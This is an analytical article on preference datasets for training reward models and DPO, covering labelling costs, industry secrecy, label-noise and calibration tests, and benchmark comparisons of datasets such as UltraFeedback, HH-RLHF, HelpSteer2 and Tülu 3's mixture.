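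The companies also write less about their methods than they used to. Most of the information Chalkidis found was from 2022 and 2023, and some recent reports don't mention whether the developers used human preferences at all. He regards competition as an obvious reason but suggests others. Developers may have turned to reasoning and images, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, or they may now use mostly AI-generated data.

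Some companies have used public data without publishing their own in return. When Meta developed Llama 2, it began training its reward models on HH-RLHF, OpenAI's two datasets and votes from online forums while it waited for its own annotations. It eventually collected about 1.4 million comparisons and released none of them. Meta later published Community Alignment, but as a research dataset, not as data used to train a Llama model.

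According to Lambert, developers often can't release the preference data they buy because data-labelling companies' standard contracts prohibit it. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have published all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it.

Dataset developers cite this secrecy themselves. *HelpSteer2* complains at the outset that most leading models come with little information about their preference data, which holds back everyone else. *The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025) also objects that the largest AI laboratories collect most human feedback and keep it "behind closed doors".

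Outsiders therefore build substitutes for the companies' internal data, but they can't compare the two. Chalkidis notes that it is unclear how closely HelpSteer or Stanford Human Preferences resembles that data. This may be one reason people keep releasing new datasets, since nobody can show that an existing substitute is good enough.

### Cheaper labels

A team no longer needs a large budget to build a substitute dataset. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a language model. The human figure was based on Google Cloud's price for classifying text and left out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. Lambert's figures for 2026 are further apart, at $1 or more for a human preference, sometimes over $10 per prompt, and less than a cent for one from a model such as GPT-4o. At Lambert's prices, labels for 64,000 pairs would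 cost less than $640 from the model and at least $64,000 from people.

Buying human data is also slow and risky. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. The customer spends the first weeks correcting misunderstandings and often throws out much of the early data. By week four or five, the customer hopes to see the model improving. If it isn't, the deliveries continue anyway, with responses from models that the customer no longer trusts. The labelling companies give priority to famous or wealthy customers, and customers who want mathematics or code data must book weeks ahead. Lambert thinks developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a finished model.

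He adds that many new teams avoid all this by using AI feedback or existing reward models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also attributes the rise of datasets labelled by GPT-4 to the cost and limited scale of human labelling.

DPO has also made datasets easier to use, and a small one can be enough to tune a large model. In 2024, developers from Argilla, Hugging Face and the Korean university KAIST tuned a 141-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 preference pairs, using a method related to DPO.

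Academic researchers can still collect human preferences for much less than Lambert's $500,000. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 for all 1,500 people, not counting platform fees, model costs and the researchers' own time. Annotators for Meta's Community Alignment earned much more, between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country.

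Low costs make it possible to release a dataset but don't give anyone a reason to publish one. They probably explain why so many of the datasets on Hugging Face were labeled by AI.

### Credit for something new

Researchers also have career reasons to release datasets. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. The track received 1,820 submissions in 2024, including HelpSteer2, and 1,995 in 2025. In 2025, 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets. This doesn't prove that reviewers prefer new datasets, because the share among all submissions could have been just as high. In a survey after the 2025 reviews, a quarter of the 851 authors who responded thought that review quality needed to improve, and one of their complaints was that reviewers cared more about new methods than practical value.

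Similar complaints predate preference datasets for chatbots. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) points out that nearly every conference asks for "novel" work, usually meaning a new algorithm or model. This can discourage researchers from testing existing methods on more data. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how the field uses datasets, describes a similar incentive to improve benchmark scores at the expense of careful experiments.

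A new preference dataset can bring both kinds of reward, because it is novel and its developers can train a reward model on it and enter that model on a leaderboard. The abstract of *HelpSteer2* reports that a reward model trained on the dataset scored 92.0% on RewardBench, higher than every other model listed on 12 June 2024. A dataset that becomes standard is also cited for years, as HH-RLHF has been.

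According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), machine learning still has no good way of rewarding work on data, including the review of other people's datasets. If so, credit is a weaker motive for releasing a dataset than it first appears, though researchers may still find releasing a new dataset more rewarding than maintaining an old one.

NeurIPS has since tried to change what it rewards. For 2026 it renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and announced that datasets should no longer be "endpoints in themselves". The call for papers invites negative results and audits of existing datasets, and doesn't require a submission to outperform earlier work. But NeurIPS had accepted audits before, so the change is mainly in emphasis.

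This circumstantial evidence shows that researchers have something to gain from releasing a new dataset, but not that any particular team released one for that reason, or that fewer datasets would exist if the incentives changed.

### When a new dataset is worth having

Many releases meet a need, so the large number of datasets is not a fault in itself. A developer who wants a chatbot to suit religious and secular users can't get the necessary comparisons from HH-RLHF, or from filtered or translated versions of it. A company that cannot accept OpenAI's terms can use HelpSteer2.

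New data can also produce better reward models. Nvidia trained Llama 3 70B on each of four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for OpenAssistant and 73.9% for HH-RLHF, even though HelpSteer2 has less than a tenth as many pairs as HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2 is Nvidia's own dataset, but its lead is large.

The fourth dataset, the original HelpSteer, came last with 66.1%, even though it was newer than HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant and had better-trained annotators. Its narrow range of business prompts may explain the low score. A developer who picked the newest dataset at the end of 2023 could have trained a worse reward model than one who stayed with HH-RLHF.

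## Can datasets be compared by size, label noise and contrast between responses?

Datasets can be compared only partly by size, label noise and contrast between responses, the measures Shen and colleagues proposed in September 2024. Later researchers have repeated some of the tests. How accuracy grows with the number of pairs is a useful measure of a dataset. Resistance to label noise is easy to misinterpret, and calibration error can make a worse dataset look better. Contrast between responses made a clear difference only for a very small reward model.

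Shen and colleagues chose four public datasets that researchers often used: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS Arena (votes from Chatbot Arena) and a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 pairs. They removed ties from the Arena data and dropped any example longer than 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so their results provide little evidence about long answers.

They trained reward models on each dataset, starting from four language models: OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion). They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, whose value as a test is disputed.

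Held-out accuracy is hard to compare across datasets because the test pairs have the same faults as the training pairs. If a fifth of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a perfect reward model would score only 80% on its held-out pairs.

### Size

Earlier estimates of how much extra data helps differed widely. OpenAI's researchers found that each doubling of their summarization data, up to 65,000 pairs, raised accuracy by about 1.1%. Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving at 2.9 million pairs.

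In the four-dataset comparison, PKU-SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, at 2.4–4.7% per doubling depending on the model. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller models did.

Each doubling of a dataset costs twice as much as the one before. At $1 a label, going from 10,000 to 20,000 pairs costs $10,000, while going from 80,000 to 160,000 costs $80,000 for what may be a similar or smaller gain.

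Shen and colleagues also drew saturation curves, which plot the share of final accuracy against the share of the dataset used. Depending on the model, training on 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of final accuracy, while PKU-SafeRLHF required at least half. They concluded that PKU-SafeRLHF has little redundancy, meaning that its later pairs still improve accuracy.

The difference between the datasets is smaller when measured in pairs instead of percentages. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training pairs, so 10–25% of it is 16,000–40,000 pairs. Half of the PKU-SafeRLHF version is about 15,000 pairs. Shen and colleagues argue that size doesn't explain the result, because LMSYS Arena is about as large as PKU-SafeRLHF and levelled off sooner. Their argument is fair for those two datasets, but not for HH-RLHF.

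The 95% threshold is also easier to reach on a dataset with low final accuracy, because random guessing already gets 50%. If final accuracy is 65%, the threshold is 61.8%, which the model reaches after making 78% of its eventual gain over guessing. If final accuracy is 90%, the threshold is 85.5%, and the model has to make 89% of that gain. A dataset with noisy labels can therefore appear to saturate early.

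On RewardBench, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The subject of the data mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety.

Most strikingly, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues don't name the task. It can't be reasoning, where HH-RLHF led at every size, and is most likely safety. If so, a small set of examples about safety did better on a safety test than a large set only partly about safety. This is good evidence for choosing relevant data, but it doesn't show that PKU-SafeRLHF is the better dataset overall.

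Liu and colleagues later found that adding more data doesn't solve the problem either. A reward model they trained on a combination of nearly all the popular preference datasets on Hugging Face did not beat one trained on their own curated mixture.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the size test with newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. One formula, based on the square root of a logarithm, fitted the gains well across model sizes and noise levels. But a single large reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment can't show how real datasets differ. The largest training set also covered only 1,000 prompts, because each prompt had 300 comparisons.

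### Flipped labels

Shen and colleagues tested resistance to label noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs and retraining the reward models. The table shows how much of its peak held-out accuracy each model kept with 30% of the pairs swapped.

| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
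| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

They describe all four datasets as "extremely noise invariant" and say that performance holds up until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. On RewardBench, chat and safety scores were also fairly stable up to that point. Most of the models were too weak at reasoning and harder chat questions to show a visible effect of noise there.

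Simple arithmetic predicts much of this. Suppose a share *q* of people prefer response A to response B, and someone then flips each label with probability *p*. A label for A in the new data is either an original label for A that survived or an original label for B that got flipped:

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q) = (1-2p)\,q + p$$

If 80% of people prefer A and *p* is 0.3, the new share is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3, or 62%. A is still the favourite. Subtracting one half from both sides shows that this is true in general:

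$$q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *p* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2*p* is positive, and *q′* stays on the same side of one half as *q*. So a reward model with enough data can still rank responses correctly when nearly half its labels have been flipped at random. At *p* = 0.5 the factor is zero, and the labels no longer indicate which response is better. *PaTaRM* (2025) confirmed this on RewardBench, where an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model fell to chance when half the labels were flipped.

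In the Bradley-Terry model, the drop from an 80% to a 62% preference reduces the score difference from 1.39 to 0.49. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect when the predicted probabilities clustered around 50% as they added noise.

Flipped labels also make a dataset effectively smaller. If 62% of votes favour A instead of 80%, it takes about nine times as many votes to be equally sure that A is the favourite. Resistance to noise therefore depends partly on how many more pairs a dataset has than it needs, so it is a poor measure of label quality unless the datasets are the same size.

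HH-RLHF has many spare pairs and still did worst on three of the four models, which may be because its labels were noisier to begin with. If 20% of labels are already wrong, flipping 30% at random raises the total to 38%, because some flips correct earlier mistakes. That is much closer to 50%, where the labels are random and there is nothing to learn from them. Shen and colleagues also suspected noisier labels, because predictions from models trained on HH-RLHF moved towards 50% faster than those from most of the others.

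### Why a share of peak accuracy misleads

The percentages in the table look reassuring partly because random guessing scores well above zero. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 65%, a coin toss would score 50/65, or 77%, of the peak. HH-RLHF's 78.9% on Llama 2 7B would then mean an accuracy of 51.3%, so the model would have lost almost everything it had learned.

The next table converts the results for Llama 2 7B into the share of accuracy above chance that survived, for three possible peaks.

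| Dataset | Share of peak kept | If peak is 65% | If peak is 75% | If peak is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.9% | 9% | 37% | 49% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 84.9% | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| UltraFeedback | 93.3% | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| LMSYS Arena | 94.6% | 77% | 84% | 87% |

Under all three assumptions, this model lost more than half of what it had learned from HH-RLHF, so "extremely noise invariant" does not fairly describe the result. The loss may be a fluke, though, because the chat version of the same model kept 92.7%. The published table has only one figure for each combination and doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

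*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the test on HH-RLHF with several training runs for each noise level. The smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, lost 0.9 points of accuracy when Wu flipped 10% of the labels, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where its accuracy fell to chance. Since 17.4 points was the model's whole gain over chance, the first three noise levels removed about 5%, 14% and 26% of what it had learned. HH-RLHF is therefore fairly resistant to random flips, but losing a quarter of that gain at 30% noise is not negligible.

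These figures also imply a clean accuracy of about 67%. If Llama 2 7B had a similar peak accuracy on HH-RLHF, its accuracy with 30% of labels flipped was about 53%.

Wu also measured the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. This gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the small model, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion parameters. The larger model may be more robust, but two models with different designs are not enough to establish a trend.

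Label noise also makes a reward model less useful for choosing between responses. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the one it scored highest, and scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit of selection shrank as noise rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its selected responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

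A test in *Beyond Binary Preferences* used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, whose labels have seven levels, from a strong preference for one response through a tie to a strong preference for the other. The researchers replaced some labels with a random level instead of flipping them.

| Labels replaced | Labels that change direction | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
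| 25% | About 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | About 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | About 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | About 43% | 53.2% |

With half of the labels replaced, the model lost about a quarter of its accuracy above chance, though only about a fifth of the labels favored the wrong response. The loss was concentrated in reasoning, where the score fell from 80% to 62%, while safety fell by two points. HelpSteer2 has fewer than 10,000 pairs, so it has few correct labels to lose.

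Small differences in that table may be due to chance. In a milder test, the same researchers shifted labels up or down by one level. The model scored 80.8% when they shifted three quarters of the labels and 84.6% when they shifted all of them. More noise should not improve the score, so a gap of nearly four points can probably arise by chance.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) found a similar curve for DPO. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise reduced the tuned model's win rate over the untuned one by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20–30 points. At 45% noise, the tuned model still won more than half of the comparisons.

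### Real mistakes are not random

The arithmetic above assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a wrong label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unrealistic because mistakes depend on the content. Its method uses the same formula but estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as response length.

The change matters because *p* must now be below one half for every kind of pair, not just on average. Suppose annotators judge well except when choosing between a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one, where they nearly always pick the long one. If such pairs make up 10% of the dataset, only about 10% of the labels are wrong. But the reward model learns to prefer long, wrong answers, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

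Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback for months, until someone reading examples noticed it. Correcting the ratings changed the chosen response in nearly half of all cases.

Many disagreements between annotators aren't mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. Annotators clearly disagreed on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Differences in length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements that the researchers examined by hand, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

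If half of all users want the short answer about necklaces, neither choice is the correct label, so the disagreement can't be treated as a flipped label. Reward models trained on majority votes still favoured one response in such cases about as strongly as when everyone agreed.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters which labels are wrong. Wu flipped 30% of the labels and found that flipping the clearest pairs did little damage, but that reward models learned almost nothing when the closest pairs were flipped. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs, and found that all three did about equal harm.

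The two results may be compatible. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the chance of a wrong label on a close pair approached one half but never exceeded it, so on average the labels still favoured the better response. Wu reversed the label on every close pair. Real annotators are unlikely to be wrong about all close pairs, but they could be wrong about most pairs of a particular kind, as in the example of long answers.

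Annotators' choices can also be weakly held. Wu asked 50 people to compare responses from HH-RLHF and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People objected to only 9% of these swaps, and many explained why the response they had rejected was better. Their original choices matched the labels in HH-RLHF just 56% of the time.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, tried to estimate the noise already in preference datasets directly. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look wrong, and got 39% for HH-RLHF, 6% for UltraFeedback and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. The order fits the suspicion that HH-RLHF is noisy, but the 39% is probably too high. They seem to have run the program on individual responses rather than pairs, since it counted 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of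 training pairs. A chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so a poor response labeled "chosen" is not necessarily a mistake. The estimate for Stanford Human Preferences, another preference dataset, was 48%, which would make its labels hardly better than chance.

Estimated noise also doesn't predict resistance to added noise well. PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest estimate of the three, yet UltraFeedback kept more of its peak accuracy on all four models. Shen and colleagues suggest that better datasets can tolerate more label noise, but their experiment had no independent measure of quality, so it can't establish this.

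### Calibration error

A reward model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, that response should win about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(m) - \mathrm{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

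Here *n_m* is the number of predictions in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of predictions, conf(*m*) is the average predicted probability in the bin, and acc(*m*) is the share of the bin's predictions that came true.

If the chosen response always comes first in a preference pair, the right answer is always "the first one", and only a model that is 100% certain every time would have no calibration error. Shen and colleagues therefore enter each test pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses the same kind of doubled test set.

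A reward model trained on UltraFeedback was better calibrated when 30% of the labels were flipped. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench was 0.086, compared with 0.183 when it was trained on the original labels.

Overconfidence explains how this can happen. A reward model that has 90% confidence in every choice but is right only 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20. If flipping 30% of the training labels weakens its predictions as in the formula above, its confidence falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3, or 66%. If it still ranks the responses in the same order, its accuracy stays at 70% and its ECE falls to 0.04. The flipped labels only lower the model's confidence and teach it nothing new about good answers. A developer could get the same benefit without damaging any labels by dividing all the model's scores by a constant.

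With half of the labels flipped, the model would give every response a 50% chance. In a doubled test set, exactly half of the answers are "the first one", so a model that had learned nothing would have an ECE of zero, the best possible value. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies models that score reasoning steps, makes the same criticism of measures that sort predictions into bins.

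That paper also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better. In the example, the overconfident and useless models both score 0.25, while the useful, cautious model trained on flipped labels scores 0.21. The Brier score therefore ranks the cautious model above the useless one, whereas ECE ranks the useless one first.

Low calibration error can also accompany real improvement. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the most accurate of three models on RewardBench had 91% accuracy and 5% ECE, while the least accurate had 70% and 27%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated models on *RewardBench 2* tend to be accurate too, though the match is imperfect. Calibration error is informative when reported next to accuracy, but on its own it could lead a developer to pick the dataset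 with the worst labels.

### Contrast between responses

If two responses are nearly identical, a reward model may have little to learn from the choice between them. To measure this, Shen and colleagues used a small language model that turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

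$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Responses with very similar meanings score close to 1, and unrelated ones close to 0.

HH-RLHF had many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, perhaps because both responses in each pair came from one family of models. Using different models doesn't guarantee contrast, however, since LMSYS Arena had the most varied set of models of the four datasets but more similar pairs than dissimilar ones.

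Shen and colleagues classified pairs with a similarity below 0.8 as "high information". They trained reward models on these pairs and compared them with models trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The high-information pairs often helped the model with 350 million parameters but made little difference for models with 1 billion or more.

They offer two explanations. The embedding model has at most 33 million parameters, so it may miss differences that a much larger reward model can detect. Or the value of a pair may depend on what the reward model has already learned, in which case no single number could describe a dataset for every model.

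A more basic problem is that two responses can be similar in meaning but differ in quality, or the reverse. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are nearly the same sentence, but only the first is correct. Two equally good poems about different subjects would count as high information, although there may be no good reason to prefer either.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) measured contrast by the difference in reward scores instead. It paired responses at various distances from the average score for a prompt and used the pairs for DPO. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the average with one equally far below it usually worked best. Training on pairs with a small gap improved the model little, but never made it worse than before DPO. This measure is closer to what developers care about, but it relies on an existing reward model, and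 any bias in that model affects which pairs look useful. The results also concern DPO, so they may not apply to training a reward model.

Contrast and label noise are also connected. Shen and colleagues cite evidence from Llama 2 that annotators agree less when two responses are close in quality. HH-RLHF's similar pairs may therefore be one cause of its noisy labels, and filtering out those pairs would change both properties.

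### What dataset developers should report

Shen and colleagues asked the developers of new preference datasets to publish three results:

- how much better a reward model gets with the whole dataset than with 10–25% of it, for several base models
- how well accuracy holds up when labels are flipped
- the calibration error of the resulting reward model

They also called for research on how the value of a pair depends on the model, and on what on-policy data would mean for a reward model.

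The comparison with 10–25% of the data is probably the most useful, because developers can use it to judge whether more of the same data is worth buying. It requires only a few extra training runs. The noise test would be more informative if developers reported how far accuracy was above chance, used the same number of pairs from each dataset and tested on carefully checked labels.

Later noise tests haven't compared datasets in this way. Wu used only HH-RLHF, *Beyond Binary Preferences* used only HelpSteer2, and the two also differed in their models and kinds of noise. The recent work on calibration compares reward models or training methods, not datasets.

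## Which datasets do best when the same model is trained on each?

UltraFeedback did best in the largest comparison from 2024, and Tülu 3's preference mixture did best in the largest one from 2025. In both, researchers trained copies of the same model on different preference datasets and gave every copy the same tests. The winners' leads are probably too large to be due to chance. The ranking of the other datasets is much less certain and depends on the model, the tests and how many pairs each dataset has.

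### UltraFeedback's lead in 2024

The earlier comparison appeared in June 2024, three months before Shen and colleagues wrote that no such comparisons existed. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the Allen Institute for AI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used DPO to tune a separate copy on each of 14 datasets, two of which were versions of UltraFeedback. They tested each copy on 11 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks into six categories and averaged the category scores.

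In the table below, "synthetic" means language models supplied the preferences, and "web" means they come from votes on forum posts. SHP-2 is the successor to Stanford Human Preferences, PRM800k contains maths solutions that people checked, and AlpacaFarm is a research project with labels from people and GPT-4. The last column gives the average without the safety category.

| Dataset | Type | Pairs | Average | Average without safety |
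|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings averaged | Synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall rating | Synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
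| Orca pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 | 50.5 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 56.9 | 50.2 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 | 50.4 |
| *Model before DPO* | | | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.2 |

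Most of the datasets changed the average score by less than 1.5 points. The better version of UltraFeedback raised it by 4.2 points, mainly by improving truthfulness (from 56.6 to 69.3) and instruction following (from 44.2 to 52.8). Every dataset changed the factuality score by less than one point. Ivison and colleagues conclude that training on existing preference data works well for improving how a model answers but poorly for adding new facts.

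The two Chatbot Arena datasets came last because training on them lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. Visitors may also dislike refusals, which would lower the score because one of the two safety tests checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Without the safety category, the 2023 votes would rise from 13th place to fourth, behind Nectar and the two versions of UltraFeedback. A developer who handles safety separately could reasonably rank that dataset near the top.

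### Why UltraFeedback might have won

Ivison and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's success to its varied prompts, its synthetic labels and its separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Averaging GPT-4's scores for these qualities worked better than using its single overall rating. HelpSteer, whose annotators also rated several qualities separately, did about as well as HH-RLHF with one seventeenth as many pairs. The strength of the models that wrote the responses seemed to matter little, since parts of UltraFeedback with responses from strong, middling and weak models gave similar results.

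The advantage of separate ratings is only 0.7 points, which is close to what chance could produce. The same PPO set-up, trained on the same version of UltraFeedback, averages 62.2 in one published table and 61.7 in another. If two runs of one experiment can differ by half a point, much of the middle of the ranking is uncertain. HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and StackExchange, for example, are only 0.3 points apart.

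Good results are also hard to attribute to synthetic labels in general, because Capybara and the Orca pairs have them too, and both finished below HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labels, so ranking them can't show which difference was responsible.

UltraFeedback had an advantage in two of the three instruction-following benchmarks. GPT-4 judges the answers in both, and it also produced UltraFeedback's labels, so a model trained on those labels should score well. But this doesn't explain UltraFeedback's first place, because it would still lead Nectar by 62.7 to 61.5 without the whole instruction-following category.

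The researchers also chose their training settings in trial runs on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which may have helped those two datasets slightly. A more important limit is that the whole ranking comes from one model. The researchers later tuned a Llama 3 model, but only on UltraFeedback.

### The same data with PPO

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison for five of the datasets with PPO. For each dataset, they trained a new reward model and then trained the policy on prompts from the same dataset. They also cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, and reran DPO on the smaller versions. Only Chatbot Arena had fewer pairs than UltraFeedback.

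| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |

The five datasets rank in the same order in both columns. The best and worst were 6.3 points apart with either method, while PPO was better by 0.7 points on average, so the choice of dataset made about nine times as much difference as the choice of algorithm.

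This is also the best evidence that UltraFeedback didn't win because of its size. It kept its lead when Nectar, HH-RLHF and StackExchange were cut to the same number of pairs, and it had also beaten the full versions of all three. Cutting those datasets to a fraction of their size lowered their scores by only 0.3 to 1.1 points.

Scores in individual categories were less stable than the averages. With Nectar, switching from DPO to PPO raised coding from 39.0 to 45.6 and lowered truthfulness from 68.1 to 60.1. Across the five datasets, PPO improved coding by 2.9 points, safety by 2.3 and reasoning by 1.3, and lowered truthfulness by 2.5. A DPO ranking of datasets for one skill therefore may not hold for PPO.

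Each PPO run began with a new reward model trained on the dataset being tested, so the PPO column also ranks the datasets as training data for reward models, based on how well the resulting chatbots performed. Testing the reward models directly can give a different ranking. Ivison and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and another on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, Nectar, HH-RLHF, StackExchange, HelpSteer and PRM800k. The mixture raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with its reward model averaged 61.6, slightly worse than the 62.2 with the UltraFeedback reward model.

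The 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on the two datasets scored almost the same on RewardBench, with 73.6 for UltraFeedback and 73.9 for the mixture. The resulting policies averaged 62.8 for UltraFeedback and 61.8 for the mixture. This one-point difference may be partly luck, but there is no sign that the mixture's good RewardBench result led to a better chatbot.

HelpSteer is another case where the two kinds of ranking differ. In Nvidia's comparison of four datasets, the reward model trained on HelpSteer scored about eight points lower on RewardBench than the one trained on HH-RLHF, but DPO on the same two datasets produced practically equal chatbots.

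### Five datasets on eight models

*When Data is the Algorithm*, which researchers at the Technical University of Munich and IBM released in November 2025, covers fewer datasets and many more models. It was among the posters at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers used DPO throughout, with the same training settings for every dataset, and compared:

- TuluDPO, the preference mixture behind Tülu 3
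- ORPO, their short name for the orpo-dpo-mix-40k mixture
- UltraFeedback
- HelpSteer, by which they mean HelpSteer2
- Code-Preference-Pairs, which sets a working program against a copy with deliberate bugs

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same instruction data, so that both had similar preparation. They then added six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which different developers had fine-tuned in different ways. The 14 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, maths and code.

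| Dataset | Pairs | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before DPO* | | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 44,218 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 | 50.16 | 58.11 |

TuluDPO came first on all eight models, but the lower rankings varied. The code dataset was last on Llama but beat HelpSteer by more than a point on Qwen. Overall, HelpSteer beat the code dataset on five models and lost to it on the other three.

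The Llama results on individual tests show how an average can hide a dataset's strengths.

| Dataset | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Instructions (IFEval) | Science questions (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before DPO* | 76.2 | 57.9 | 72.5 | 55.0 |
| TuluDPO | 79.5 | 67.2 | 80.4 | 57.9 |
| ORPO | 82.0 | 64.6 | 71.7 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 61.6 | 71.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 76.9 | 59.2 | 73.9 | 54.5 |
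| Code-Preference-Pairs | 76.4 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 45.1 |

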